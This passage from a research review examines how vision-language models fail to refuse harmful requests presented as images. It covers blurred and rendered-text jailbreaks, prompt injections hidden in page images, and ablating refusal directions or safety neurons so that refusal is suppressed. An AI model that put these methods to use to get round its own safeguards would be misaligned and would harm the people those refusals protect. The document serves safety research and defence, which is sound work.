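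All four models, which were older versions of LLaVA and VILA, understood nearly all of the harmless questions as plain text, but noticeably fewer when the key words were in an image. A drop in harmful answers could therefore have occurred because the models read the images poorly.

Downer and colleagues then looked only at the responses in which a model had either refused or addressed the request. Among these, refusals were less common when the harmful words were in an image. The drop was clearest for medical requests, which the models had mostly refused as text. Refusal rates changed less for cyberattacks and hate speech, because the models had seldom refused those requests as text.

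This comparison comes close to measuring a coverage gap directly, but the typed part of the request changed too. The model has to fill the blanks in a sentence from a list, which might weaken refusals even if the list were typed, and the study did not test that version. The software also left at least one harmful phrase in the typed text in a quarter of the 80 requests checked.

### When rendering makes an attack weaker

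Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, submitted 1,000 harmful prompts both as typed text and as images of exactly the same text. Each image came with a neutral typed instruction to follow the text in it. For the three commercial models, they turned off the hosting service's default filters.

| Model | Typed text | Best result with an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
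| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Images were less effective than text on every model, although the difference for Qwen was negligible. If the safety training simply covered text better than images, we would expect images to be more effective.

However, all of the prompts already contained text jailbreaks, and 229 used GCG's optimised strings of tokens. A picture of such a string doesn't give the model the same tokens. The success rate of the GCG prompts fell from 76.4% to 4.9% on GPT-4o and from 59.4% to 11.4% on Claude when the prompts were shown as images.

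Broken GCG strings can't be the whole explanation, since the GCG prompts worked as well on Qwen in images as in text. The success rate of ordinary written jailbreaks on Claude also fell by half in images, from 42.8% to 21.0%. The study mainly shows that text jailbreaks often work less well as images, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to a plain harmful request in each form.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also varied the size of the type and compared each image with its text using embedding models. These turn an image or a text into a vector so that items with similar meanings get similar vectors. When both vectors have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is

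d = √(2 − 2 cos θ)

A distance of 0 means the vectors are identical, and about 1.41 means they are at right angles. With one embedding model, JinaCLIP, the average distance fell from 1.265 at the smallest font size to 1.090 at the largest. Attacks succeeded more often at font sizes where the distance was smaller, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.93 across the models.

Much of that pattern seems to come from type too small to read. Each correlation is calculated from twelve averages, one for each type size. Without the two smallest sizes, the published averages give JinaCLIP correlations of −0.57 for Qwen, −0.13 for Mistral, +0.21 for GPT-4o and +0.80 for Claude. Claude's positive correlation depends mostly on the smallest size it could read reliably, where attacks worked best. Closeness to text is therefore a fair sign that a model can read an image, but a poor predictor of whether it will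 refuse the request.

### When degraded text weakens refusals

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) seems to contradict this conclusion. Song, Han and colleagues put 770 harmful requests into a role-play story, turned the text into images at a range of resolutions, and separately asked each model to transcribe the images.

At the lowest resolutions, the models could read almost none of the text and the attacks failed. At the highest, they could read nearly all of it, and attacks succeeded about as often as with typed text. At intermediate resolutions, the models could still read most of the text, and attacks succeeded much more often than at either extreme.

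| Model | Typed text | Image at the most successful resolution | Characters transcribed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 36.7% | 86.2% | 95.4% |

The third column gives the highest of several results, which slightly favors images. But with 770 requests, chance can't explain an increase of 43 percentage points.

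Song and colleagues attribute the increase to "cognitive overload", meaning that the effort of reading leaves the model less capacity to judge harm. Other kinds of damage, such as noise and hidden characters, also raised success rates on two models, but blur had a far larger effect. The success rate on ByteDance's Doubao was 3.5% with undamaged images, 46.9% with blurred ones and no more than 13.8% with any other kind of damage. If effort is the cause, blurred text should also have been by far the hardest to read, but the published comparison doesn't include a measure of how hard each kind of damage made the text to read.

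A coverage gap would explain the results equally well. Safety training may cover clear pictures of text, directly or through their similarity to typed text, but not blurred ones. Training a model on refusals of blurred requests could help distinguish this explanation from a shortage of capacity. If the model then refused new blurred requests that were just as hard to read, a shortage of capacity is very unlikely to have been the main problem.

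### Whether both legibility findings can be true

The findings are compatible if poor legibility makes a model less likely to read the request correctly but can also make it less likely to refuse a request it has read correctly. The figures below are invented and assume that every answer is useful.

| Invented image | Recovers the request | Does not refuse, if recovered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
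| Very blurred | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Slightly blurred | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Clear | 100% | 5% | 5% |

If we compare only the first two images, legibility seems to help an attack, but if we compare only the last two, it seems to hurt.

*One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026) provides some evidence that illegibility and refusal are separate obstacles to image jailbreaks. The researchers chose 50 jailbreak prompts that had worked as typed text on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but failed as degraded images. At the smallest font size, GPT-4o couldn't read 35 of them and refused 10. After they altered the images to make them easier for models to interpret, GPT-4o couldn't read 10 and refused 28, and only one attack succeeded.

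Better reading therefore led mainly to more refusals. GPT-4o had answered all 50 prompts when they were typed, so at least in this sample it was more cautious with images than with text.

Claude behaved differently with heavily blurred images. It gave empty replies to 39 of the 50 at first. After the changes, it gave empty replies to 14, and 14 of the attacks succeeded. Making the text readable was often enough for an attack on Claude to succeed.

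That makes it plausible that both findings are true, but the studies still conflict on the effect of moderate image damage. In Song and colleagues' tests, it raised success rates sharply. When Balakrishnan and colleagues applied a moderate blur, the rate fell slightly on all four models, including from 18.0% to 14.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Song and colleagues had found very vulnerable. The only sign of a peak was Claude's result at the smallest readable type, which was just a few points high.

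The different prompts may explain the conflict. Claude refused all of Song and colleagues' role-play prompts when they were typed as text, so its refusal rate had a lot of room to fall. In the other study, it answered nearly half of the typed prompts even without any damage to the text. Testing one set of plain requests at every level of damage, and recording both transcription and refusal for each image, would show whether the peak is real.

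### Commands inside documents

In a prompt injection, someone hides a command in a document or web page that a model will read for a user. The command may be harmless, but the model should still ignore it because it didn't come from the user.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, tested whether models obey commands hidden in a document less when the document is an image. They asked six models questions about 191 documents, providing each document both as text and as page images with the same words. The hidden commands told the model to add a marker after its answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace the answer with a set phrase. Each cell gives the obedience rate for images, then for text.

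| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.0% / 73.8% | 11.4% / 71.7% | 78.0% / 98.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.0% / 78.0% | 0.0% / 72.1% | 1.1% / 29.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.0% / 2.5% | 0.0% / 5.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.3% / 94.0% | 59.8% / 97.9% | 0.2% / 30.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% / 65.1% | 1.9% / 61.6% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
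| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6% / 64.9% | 6.7% / 89.3% | 0.0% / 3.6% |

Models followed commands less often in images than in text in all 18 comparisons, often by a wide margin. But Qwen still replaced its answer 78.0% of the time when the command was in an image, a serious weakness that an average over the three commands would hide.

Poor reading doesn't explain the drop. Liu and colleagues found that, on documents where Qwen answered the question perfectly from both text and images, it added the marker 72.4% of the time with text and 3.4% with images. Models could often transcribe a command and identify it as a command without obeying it. Qwen was also far more likely to obey a transcript of a page than the page itself.

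The protection is fragile. Larger type and sharper images each made Qwen follow commands more often. When a command in an image told Qwen to add a marker, changing the command's wording and placement raised the rate at which it complied to more than 50%. When an attacker could try eight different commands, most of the difference between images and text disappeared for Qwen and Gemini in the two milder tasks, though not for GPT-5-nano. Using images can also make answers less accurate. On questions that required combining two passages, Qwen's score with images was 62% of its score with text.

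These results show that a model may treat words in an image more as text to read than as instructions to follow, but they aren't evidence about refusals because the commands were harmless. Liu and colleagues found that obedience rose when the user authorized the command, even though the page stayed the same. The typed part of a visual jailbreak usually gives such authorization, and in Gong and colleagues' tests, FigStep rarely worked on LLaVA-1.5 without it.

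This is another reason why Balakrishnan and colleagues' prompts may have worked less well as images. A text jailbreak consists largely of instructions, and a model may give those instructions less weight when they appear in a picture, even when the user asks it to follow them. The attack could then succeed less often even if the model had also become less likely to refuse the harmful request itself.

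## What happens inside the model when harm arrives through an image

Refusal rates can show that a model responds differently to a picture than to the same request in words, but not why. A model that answers may have failed to detect the harm in the picture, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining activations, the vectors that each layer of the backbone passes to the next. This requires access to the model's parameters, so the evidence comes from open models, none with more than about 32 billion parameters.

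### Measuring and changing a refusal direction

A refusal direction is a direction in these activations along which refused and answered requests differ. To find one, researchers run a model on many prompts and record the activation at one layer, usually for the last token of the prompt. They then subtract the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones. In the notation of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026),

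r = (1/|R|) Σ h(x) over x in R − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over x in N

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x, R is the set of refused prompts and N is the set of answered ones. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, researchers can use it to change an activation in two ways:

- Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction: h′ = h + αr̂.
- Ablation removes whatever amount the activation already contains: h′ = h − (r̂ · h)r̂.

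Suppose a model refuses lasagna requests, and its activations have only two numbers instead of thousands. If the activations average (5, 2) on lasagna requests and (1, 2) on requests for other recipes, the difference is r = (4, 0), and the unit vector in that direction is r̂ = (1, 0). Ablation turns (5, 2) into (0, 2), and steering with α = 4 turns (1, 2) into (5, 2).

The difference between the two averages shows only a correlation. Lasagna requests also mention pasta more often, so the direction might track pasta rather than refusal. But if ablating the direction makes the model give the lasagna recipe, and steering with it makes the model refuse to explain pancakes, then the direction affects refusal.

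*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that removing one direction from text models' activations at every layer and token position largely disabled refusal on a set of 100 harmful instructions. Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

Later studies complicate this account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions for 11 kinds of refusal differed, although steering along each had much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A review in *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Some text jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

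### What triggers a refusal in ten models

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li and colleagues first tested which parts of an input trigger refusal. Using 472 harmful requests, they combined three kinds of typed prompt with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a safe photograph, a harmful picture and the request written out in the image. The typed prompt was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the image.

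With the neutral question, all ten models refused written requests more often than harmful pictures. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had the lowest refusal rate for both, and Qwen3.5-9B had the highest for pictures. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering refused nearly as many written requests as the standard version (93.9% against 100%) but far fewer pictures (50.8% against 93.4%).

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on how much harmful text the model can extract from the input. The results with harmless questions unrelated to the picture support this. Models refused these questions 3.5% to 41.6% of the time when shown a harmful picture, and much of that had little to do with harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5% of the questions with no image, 18.4% with a safe photograph and 18.6% with a harmful picture. Qwen3-VL-32B did react to the content of the picture, refusing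 1.1% with no image, 8.8% with a safe photograph and 24.8% with a harmful picture.

The team kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as typed text. The test therefore measures how well existing refusals extend to images, but provides little evidence about requests on which safety training was already weak.

### The search for safety neurons

The team then looked for the parts of the backbone that produce these refusals. A neuron, in their sense, is a single number at a fixed place in one layer, and each model has about a million candidates. The search had three steps:

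1. Software compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones it answered, and keeps about 2,000 neurons whose values differ most.
2. For the strongest candidates, it replaces the neuron's value with its average on harmless requests and measures how much less likely the model is to begin with a refusal. The drop has to be significantly larger than for a set of control neurons.
3. The researchers silence every neuron found so far and search again, because other neurons can take over when the main ones are silent.

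In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three rounds of this search found 76, 22 and 7 neurons, so the first round alone would have missed more than a quarter of them.

They ran the search once with typed requests and once with 2,417 harmful pictures and as many safe ones, each paired with the same neutral question. The last two columns give refusal rates before and after they silenced the neurons found with text. The rates for typed requests are averages over the eight image conditions.

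| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Typed harmful request | Harmful picture, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | 84.8% → 12.8% | 62.1% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | 93.0% → 6.0% | 56.3% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | 98.3% → 87.2% | 89.2% → 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | 97.0% → 70.0% | 88.7% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | 98.3% → 90.3% | 93.4% → 60.7% |
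| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | 97.9% → 57.9% | 50.8% → 41.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | 88.3% → 45.2% | 57.8% → 44.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | 89.3% → 40.4% | 55.4% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | 98.4% → 71.7% | 89.1% → 62.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | 72.5% → 7.5% | 10.4% → 10.6% |

The last column is the most informative. Silencing these neurons made nine of the ten models less likely to refuse harmful pictures, even though the researchers found the neurons without using any pictures. Across all ten models, the refusal rate fell by an average of 20 percentage points. So the models must use at least part of the same mechanism to refuse harmful text and harmful pictures.

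It can't be the whole mechanism, though, because Qwen3-VL-2B lost almost all its refusals of typed requests but kept more than half its refusals of pictures. Some of the remaining picture refusals must depend on something the text search did not find.

The search with pictures didn't find it either. Silencing the visual neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection, but on new pictures the effect was small and inconsistent. In Qwen3-VL-2B, silencing them raised refusal from 56% to 80%. More than four fifths of the harmful pictures in the search came from one dataset, and Li and colleagues suspect the neurons respond to visual features common in that collection.

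The search found no visual neurons in GLM or Gemma, but the two results need different interpretations. GLM refused only 5.7% of the pictures used in the search, so there was hardly any refusal behavior to find. Gemma refused more than 90%, measured by counting refusal phrases, yet no single neuron passed the test. Its refusals of pictures must come from many neurons with small effects or from something the search could not detect.

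Silencing neurons can also remove the usual wording of a refusal without changing the model's decision to refuse. On a separate set of typed requests, silencing Gemma's text neurons lowered the rate of refusals containing a stock phrase by 23.5 points, but the refusal rate measured by a judge model fell by only 2 points. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two rates fell by 22.5 and 21 points, so its neurons seem to affect the decision. The table uses the judge model's rates, which are less affected by this problem.

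### Five directions against fifty

Li and colleagues also looked for the directions that best separate harmful inputs from safe ones, then removed more and more of them from one layer. They conclude that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate changed. The figures in parentheses show the change when the same number of random directions was removed.

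| Directions removed | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (−1) | −30 (−5) |
| 5 | −5 (−1) | −33 (−11) |
| 50 | −6 (−3) | −53 (−25) |
| 100 | −7 (−3) | −43 (−16) |

This is weaker evidence than the neuron search. The effect on text levels off after five directions are removed, but by then the refusal rate has fallen by only five points, so the model still refuses most of the text requests it refused before. The method may have found everything that matters in five directions, or it may have missed most of it. GLM is a better example, since removing five text directions lowered its refusal rate by 48 points and removing 50 lowered it by 52.

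For pictures, much of the growth in the drop between five and 50 directions also occurs with random directions. After subtracting the random effect, the drop grows only from 22 to 28 points. The random result also suggests that refusals of pictures are fragile and that almost any kind of damage can make the model answer.

The paper acknowledges that it can't separate the complexity of visual safety from the complexity of images in general. The study examined only the backbone, not the vision encoder or the projector, and did not cover how attention moves information between tokens. The paper uses "diffuse" to mean that visual safety does not depend on a few neurons, not that it is absent.

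### Refusal directions found in text and applied to images

Two other studies from 2026 seem to find the opposite, that text and images share a refusal direction. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for each type of input in three models that accept text, images and audio. The directions were closely aligned, especially in the final layer.

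They nonetheless found that the text direction worked less well for images. They averaged the difference between the activation for an image or audio input and the activation for text with the same meaning, then removed the part along the refusal direction. They call the remainder drift. In the two-number example, drift would change only the second number.

As drift increased, refused and answered harmful inputs overlapped more along the refusal direction, and attacks succeeded more often. Image-only inputs drifted the most.

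To test for causation, the researchers subtracted the drift from the activations. This can't directly increase refusal at that layer, because the drift is at right angles to the refusal direction. But activations in later layers then moved toward refusal, much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. Adjusting the strength of the correction for each input reduced the attack success rate for images from 82.1% to 17.1% on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 83.8% to 48.5% on Qwen3-Omni-30B. Those rates count only responses that showed the model had understood the request, so confusion is unlikely to explain the drop.

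The correction transferred better to some tests than to others. On MM-SafetyBench, it reduced the attack success rate against MiniCPM-o-4.5 only from 69.8% to 65.4%. Guo and colleagues used one drift direction for images, audio, video and their combinations, and they note that separate directions might describe the changes better.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tried steering three models with refusal directions computed only from text. They asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images while amplifying each activation's existing component along the refusal direction. At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carries information about images too. But over-refusal was severe at some layers, and at one layer of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of the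 safe images.

The cause was a component that all images shared. In Gemma 3, the activations for both safe and unsafe images had high values along the refusal direction, so amplifying that direction pushed both toward refusal. The team estimated the shared component by averaging activations for plain images in random colors, which have no harmful or harmless content, and then subtracted it. This separated safe and unsafe images much better.

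| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |

The figures show refusal rates before and after the full method, which also chooses the layer and strength. When the team left out the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. A fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a different side effect. Its accuracy on a test of college-level questions with images fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

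The low refusal rates before steering don't necessarily show a gap in the coverage of safety training, because captioning an unsafe picture differs from helping someone do what it shows. The models very likely represent some of the same information for text and images, since directions computed from text could be used to identify unsafe images.

### Images that move activations away from refusal

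Earlier studies described the problem as a shift in activations that occurs whenever an image is present. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B harmful typed requests along with harmless images that were not needed to answer them. A judge model rated 61.5% of the responses unsafe, versus 1.9% for the requests alone. The image's content hardly mattered, since a blank image gave 56.9% and an image with added noise gave 57.2%.

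Researchers plotted LLaVA's activations and found that inputs with images formed a separate group from text-only inputs. They then estimated the shift that a meaningless image causes in the activations for each request, and corrected for it. This lowered the rate of unsafe responses to 3.2% with the original images, without any training. LLaVA evidently still had the ability to refuse those requests, but the images had suppressed it.

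Part of this result may not generalize. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) later tried the same correction on HADES requests with generated pictures. The attack success rate against LLaVA fell only from 77.3% to 73.8%, and the model's scores on ordinary tasks dropped sharply.

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) proposed that the shift makes harmful inputs appear safe to the model. They compared requests with a related image to the same requests with a written caption instead. For captioned requests, a simple classifier trained on activations from LLaVA-1.5 or MiniGPT-4 could tell harmful from harmless about 90% of the time. With images, a classifier trained the same way was right only about 65% of the time.

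When trained on text, the classifier labeled about 70% of harmful inputs with images as safe. Attacks also succeeded more often in groups of inputs whose activations had shifted further toward the safe side. This agrees with the overlapping groups that Gong and colleagues found in FigStep's images, and it also shows that the harmful inputs shift toward the safe side.

The captions are a good but imperfect control for wording. A model wrote them after seeing the request, so they may make explicit a danger that is only implied in the picture.

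### Recognizing harm without refusing it

Wei and colleagues dispute the claim that models fail to perceive the harm. They point out that the evidence comes largely from requests whose typed text no longer names the harmful subject. The new wording could have caused the jailbreak, and the picture may be too vague to convey an abstract harm such as fraud. They kept the typed request explicitly harmful and only added an image.

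In LLaVA-1.5 and two other older models, activations formed three groups: harmless inputs, harmful inputs that the model refused, and harmful inputs that it answered. The harmful inputs that were answered did not mix with the harmless ones, which suggests that the models still distinguished between them. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality. The researchers call their explanation "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse".

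They computed a jailbreak direction d by subtracting the average activation for refused harmful inputs from the average for answered ones. This is the calculation that Guo and colleagues used for their refusal direction, with the sign reversed. The effect of an image is then the movement it causes along d:

s = (h(image and text) − h(text alone)) · d

This movement was larger for harmful inputs the model answered than for those it refused, and near zero for harmless inputs. It was also larger when the picture contained more harmful detail or matched the typed request more closely.

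Interventions provide the stronger evidence. Removing the movement lowered the attack success rate against LLaVA on HADES requests with generated pictures from 77.3% to 12.2%. Increasing it turned 68% to 80% of refused requests into harmful answers. These results show that the movement affects refusal, but they can't show what the model perceived. A warning in an answer shows only that the model could link the topic with danger at some point while writing.

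The two explanations may describe different inputs. If a harmful request is in the typed text, the model can recognize it, but an image can still suppress the refusal. If only the picture contains the harmful subject, the model may never form a clear representation of the harm.

A test by Lee and colleagues makes both accounts harder to prove. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse requests in which an image and a question are harmful only together, like the open fire and the cold hands. Four standard methods found directions in its activations that perfectly separated harmful pairs from harmless ones, so the activations contained information about the combined danger.

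If the model used those directions to decide whether to refuse, removing them should have removed its refusals. Before any directions were removed, 76.2% of its answers were safe. Removing any of the four lowered that figure by 2.5 to 7.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5 points. The methods that lowered it more mostly did so by making the output incoherent.

A direction that detects harm therefore does not necessarily control refusal. Recognition may still play a part, because the same information could exist in several places, so that removing one copy has little effect, much as backup neurons took over in the search by Li and colleagues. But the result does undermine any explanation of why the model refused or answered that rests only on what a classifier can find in the activations. The 65% accuracy reported by Zou and colleagues may be a consequence of how LLaVA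 represents images, not the reason its refusals failed.

### Do the findings conflict?

Li and colleagues found a visual safety system spread over 50 or more directions that separate harmful pictures from safe ones, which can differ in many ways. Guo and colleagues compared only harmful inputs and found that text and images share a direction that separates refusals from answers. This is the sharpest apparent conflict in the evidence, but the two results measure different things. Models could recognize harmful pictures through many scattered features and still refuse them through the mechanism they use for text.

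A refusal mechanism that text and images share, but that images trigger only weakly, would explain most of these results. Silencing neurons identified with text makes models refuse fewer images. Refusal directions align across input types, directions from text can make models refuse unsafe images, and several corrections restore refusals without new training. These findings would be unlikely if images needed an entirely separate refusal mechanism that safety training had never built. The main evidence that something else also contributes is that Qwen3-VL-2B still refused some images after the neurons were silenced.

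The studies disagree more seriously about the direction in which images shift a model. Zou and colleagues found a shift toward the side associated with safe requests, while D'Incà and colleagues found that images of every kind lay well toward refusal. The studies used different models, and models react differently even to a blank image. LLaVA-1.5 refused harmful requests less often when a blank image was added, but Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B refused 95.6% of typed harmful requests with a blank image and 85.6% without one. The direction of the shift probably depends on how the developer trained the model.

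That can't be the full explanation, because Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of safe images before steering, even though their activations lay well along the refusal direction. Refusal seems to depend more on where an image's activation lies relative to those of other images than on whether it passes some fixed point, which would explain why subtracting the average activation for plain colored images helped so much.

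These findings suggest that safety training on text built a refusal mechanism that images can also activate, so the coverage gap is often a weak connection to that mechanism rather than a missing one. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that a shortage of image safety data doesn't fully explain why models refuse text and answer an equivalent image. That shortage could still be why the connection is weak, since nothing in text-only training would have strengthened it, but we can't tell from activations alone.

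### Implications for the four regions

Rendered text is the image content most strongly linked to refusal, even when it isn't part of the task. Li and colleagues asked models a harmless question while showing them an image that contained an unrelated harmful request, and most models refused more often than when the image was a harmful picture. Rendered-text attacks on current models may therefore rely more on disguises and instructions than on a basic failure to refuse text in images.

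For pictured objects and scenes, the failure seems to come before refusal, when the picture should trigger it. The refusal mechanism works once triggered, but pictures trigger it usually in Qwen3.5-9B and rarely in GLM. If that is where the failure occurs, teaching a model to connect harmful pictures with refusals it already makes might take fewer examples than building those refusals from scratch. The reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B has a low refusal rate on pictures, which suggests that the connection can also weaken. Its reasoning may have led it to a harmless interpretation, but the study didn't examine that reasoning.

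When an image and a question are harmful only in combination, improving a model's recognition of the harm may not be enough to make it refuse. Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can contain a clear signal of the combined danger without that signal controlling its response. A developer who measured only the signal could conclude that the model was safe before it had learned to refuse.

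The evidence is weaker for optimised images, which may convey no meaning. Wei and colleagues found that removing the movement along their jailbreak direction lowered the success rate of a HADES attack with an optimised image from 76.1% to 11.3% on LLaVA. The optimised image may have suppressed refusal in the same way as ordinary pictures, but the harmful picture or written text that HADES combines it with could also have caused the movement. Measuring the movement for the optimised image alone would show whether it works in the same way.

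## Training and filtering experiments on image inputs

If models answer harmful requests in images because their safety training lacked such examples, adding them should restore refusals. The improvement should be largest for images like the ones added, and extra text examples should help much less. Researchers have tested all three predictions, mostly on small open models. The first is well supported, but the other two hold only in some experiments.

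### Refusals before and after image safety training

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) introduced VLGuard, the first public safety training set for vision-language models. They first checked whether visual training had weakened existing refusals by giving text-only requests to several of these models and to the language models they were built on. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as an answer.

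| Model | Harmful instructions answered | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions that sound harmful, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (backbone of LLaVA-1.5) | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, retrained on cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (backbone of MiniGPT-v2) | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

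Visual training made the models more willing to answer almost anything, including harmless questions about how to "shoot" a photograph. Harmful material in the training data was part of the cause. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged 247 of LLaVA's training samples, but retraining without them restored only some of the lost refusals.

So visual training did some damage, though Li, Guo and colleagues found none in LLaVA-1.5 with a different set of requests. The damage looks too small to explain the failures with images, because LLaVA answered 6.5% of the typed instructions but 90.4% of FigStep's requests in images. The two sets contain different requests, but the gap is very large.

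VLGuard's training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones, covering privacy, risky behavior, deception and hate speech. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a reply explaining the problem. Each safe image comes with a harmless instruction, which the model should follow, and a harmful one, which it should refuse. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and replies.

Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA on this set together with 5,000 ordinary examples. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same ordinary examples and an existing set of text safety examples. The table gives the share of requests each version answered.

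| Safety examples added to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Typed harmful instructions, no image | Harmful instruction about a safe image | Harmful image | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| Text only | 0.0% | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% |
| VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These results are strong evidence of a coverage gap. Training on text examples eliminated the model's answers to harmful typed instructions but hardly changed its answers to FigStep, while training on a small set with images fixed both. The second column of results shows that refusals learned from text did not carry over even when the harmful instruction was typed and the picture beside it was safe.

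The improvement also extended to inputs unlike those in the training set. VLGuard contains no FigStep attacks, although its memes and advertisements do include text in images. In another test, Zong and colleagues removed the privacy examples from a smaller training set of 500 images, and the model still stopped answering requests about harmful privacy-related images.

This result fits the idea that images trigger an existing refusal mechanism too weakly better than it fits a narrow version of the coverage hypothesis, which doesn't predict it. In that version, each kind of image needs its own training examples. Wei and colleagues likewise restored many of LLaVA's refusals without any training.

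MiniGPT-v2 still answered 12.4% of requests about harmful images when it was trained on the VLGuard examples after its normal training. Optimised images also still made the retrained models more harmful, though less than they did the original models.

Adding ordinary examples to the safety training reduced over-refusal. Before the training, LLaVA refused 8.8% of the harmless questions that sounded harmful. Training on VLGuard alone raised that to 58.4%, and adding 5,000 ordinary examples brought it down to 19.2%. Text-only ordinary examples worked just as well. Ordinary examples may also protect general ability. In *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024), a safety-trained model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, rose from 66.7 to 70.0 as the number of safe training samples grew from 1,000 to 40,000.

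### Unlearning on text alone

An experiment published a few months later seems to contradict the text-only result. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain outputs. They changed only the backbone and used only text. Training minimized

L = −0.5 ℓ_harm + ℓ_refuse + ℓ_normal

Here ℓ_harm is −log p(harmful answer | harmful request). It enters the loss with a minus sign, so training raises it and makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term, ℓ_refuse, is the same quantity for a refusal, and training lowers it. The third term measures how far the model's outputs on harmless questions have moved from the original model's.

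The team compared this with three kinds of training on images: refusal training on FigStep, refusal training on JailBreakV (a collection of attacks from eight sources), and unlearning on FigStep. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

| Training given to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Typed harmful requests | *Jailbreak in pieces* images | JailBreakV test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
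| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Refusals, FigStep | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% |
| Refusals, JailBreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |

Text-only unlearning reduced both kinds of image attack at least as much as any training on images. It also cut the success rate of the *Jailbreak in pieces* images on LLaVA-1.6 from 54.9% to 2.1%. Teaching refusals with a single type of image barely helped against other types. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether the data include images.

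A simple coverage account can't explain this result, because the unlearned model never trained on harmful requests in images. But that account concerns inputs, and unlearning acts partly on outputs. A harmful answer is text whether the request was typed or shown in an image. If training makes the backbone less likely to write such an answer, it can also make the model less likely to comply with a request in a photograph, even if the photograph doesn't trigger a refusal.

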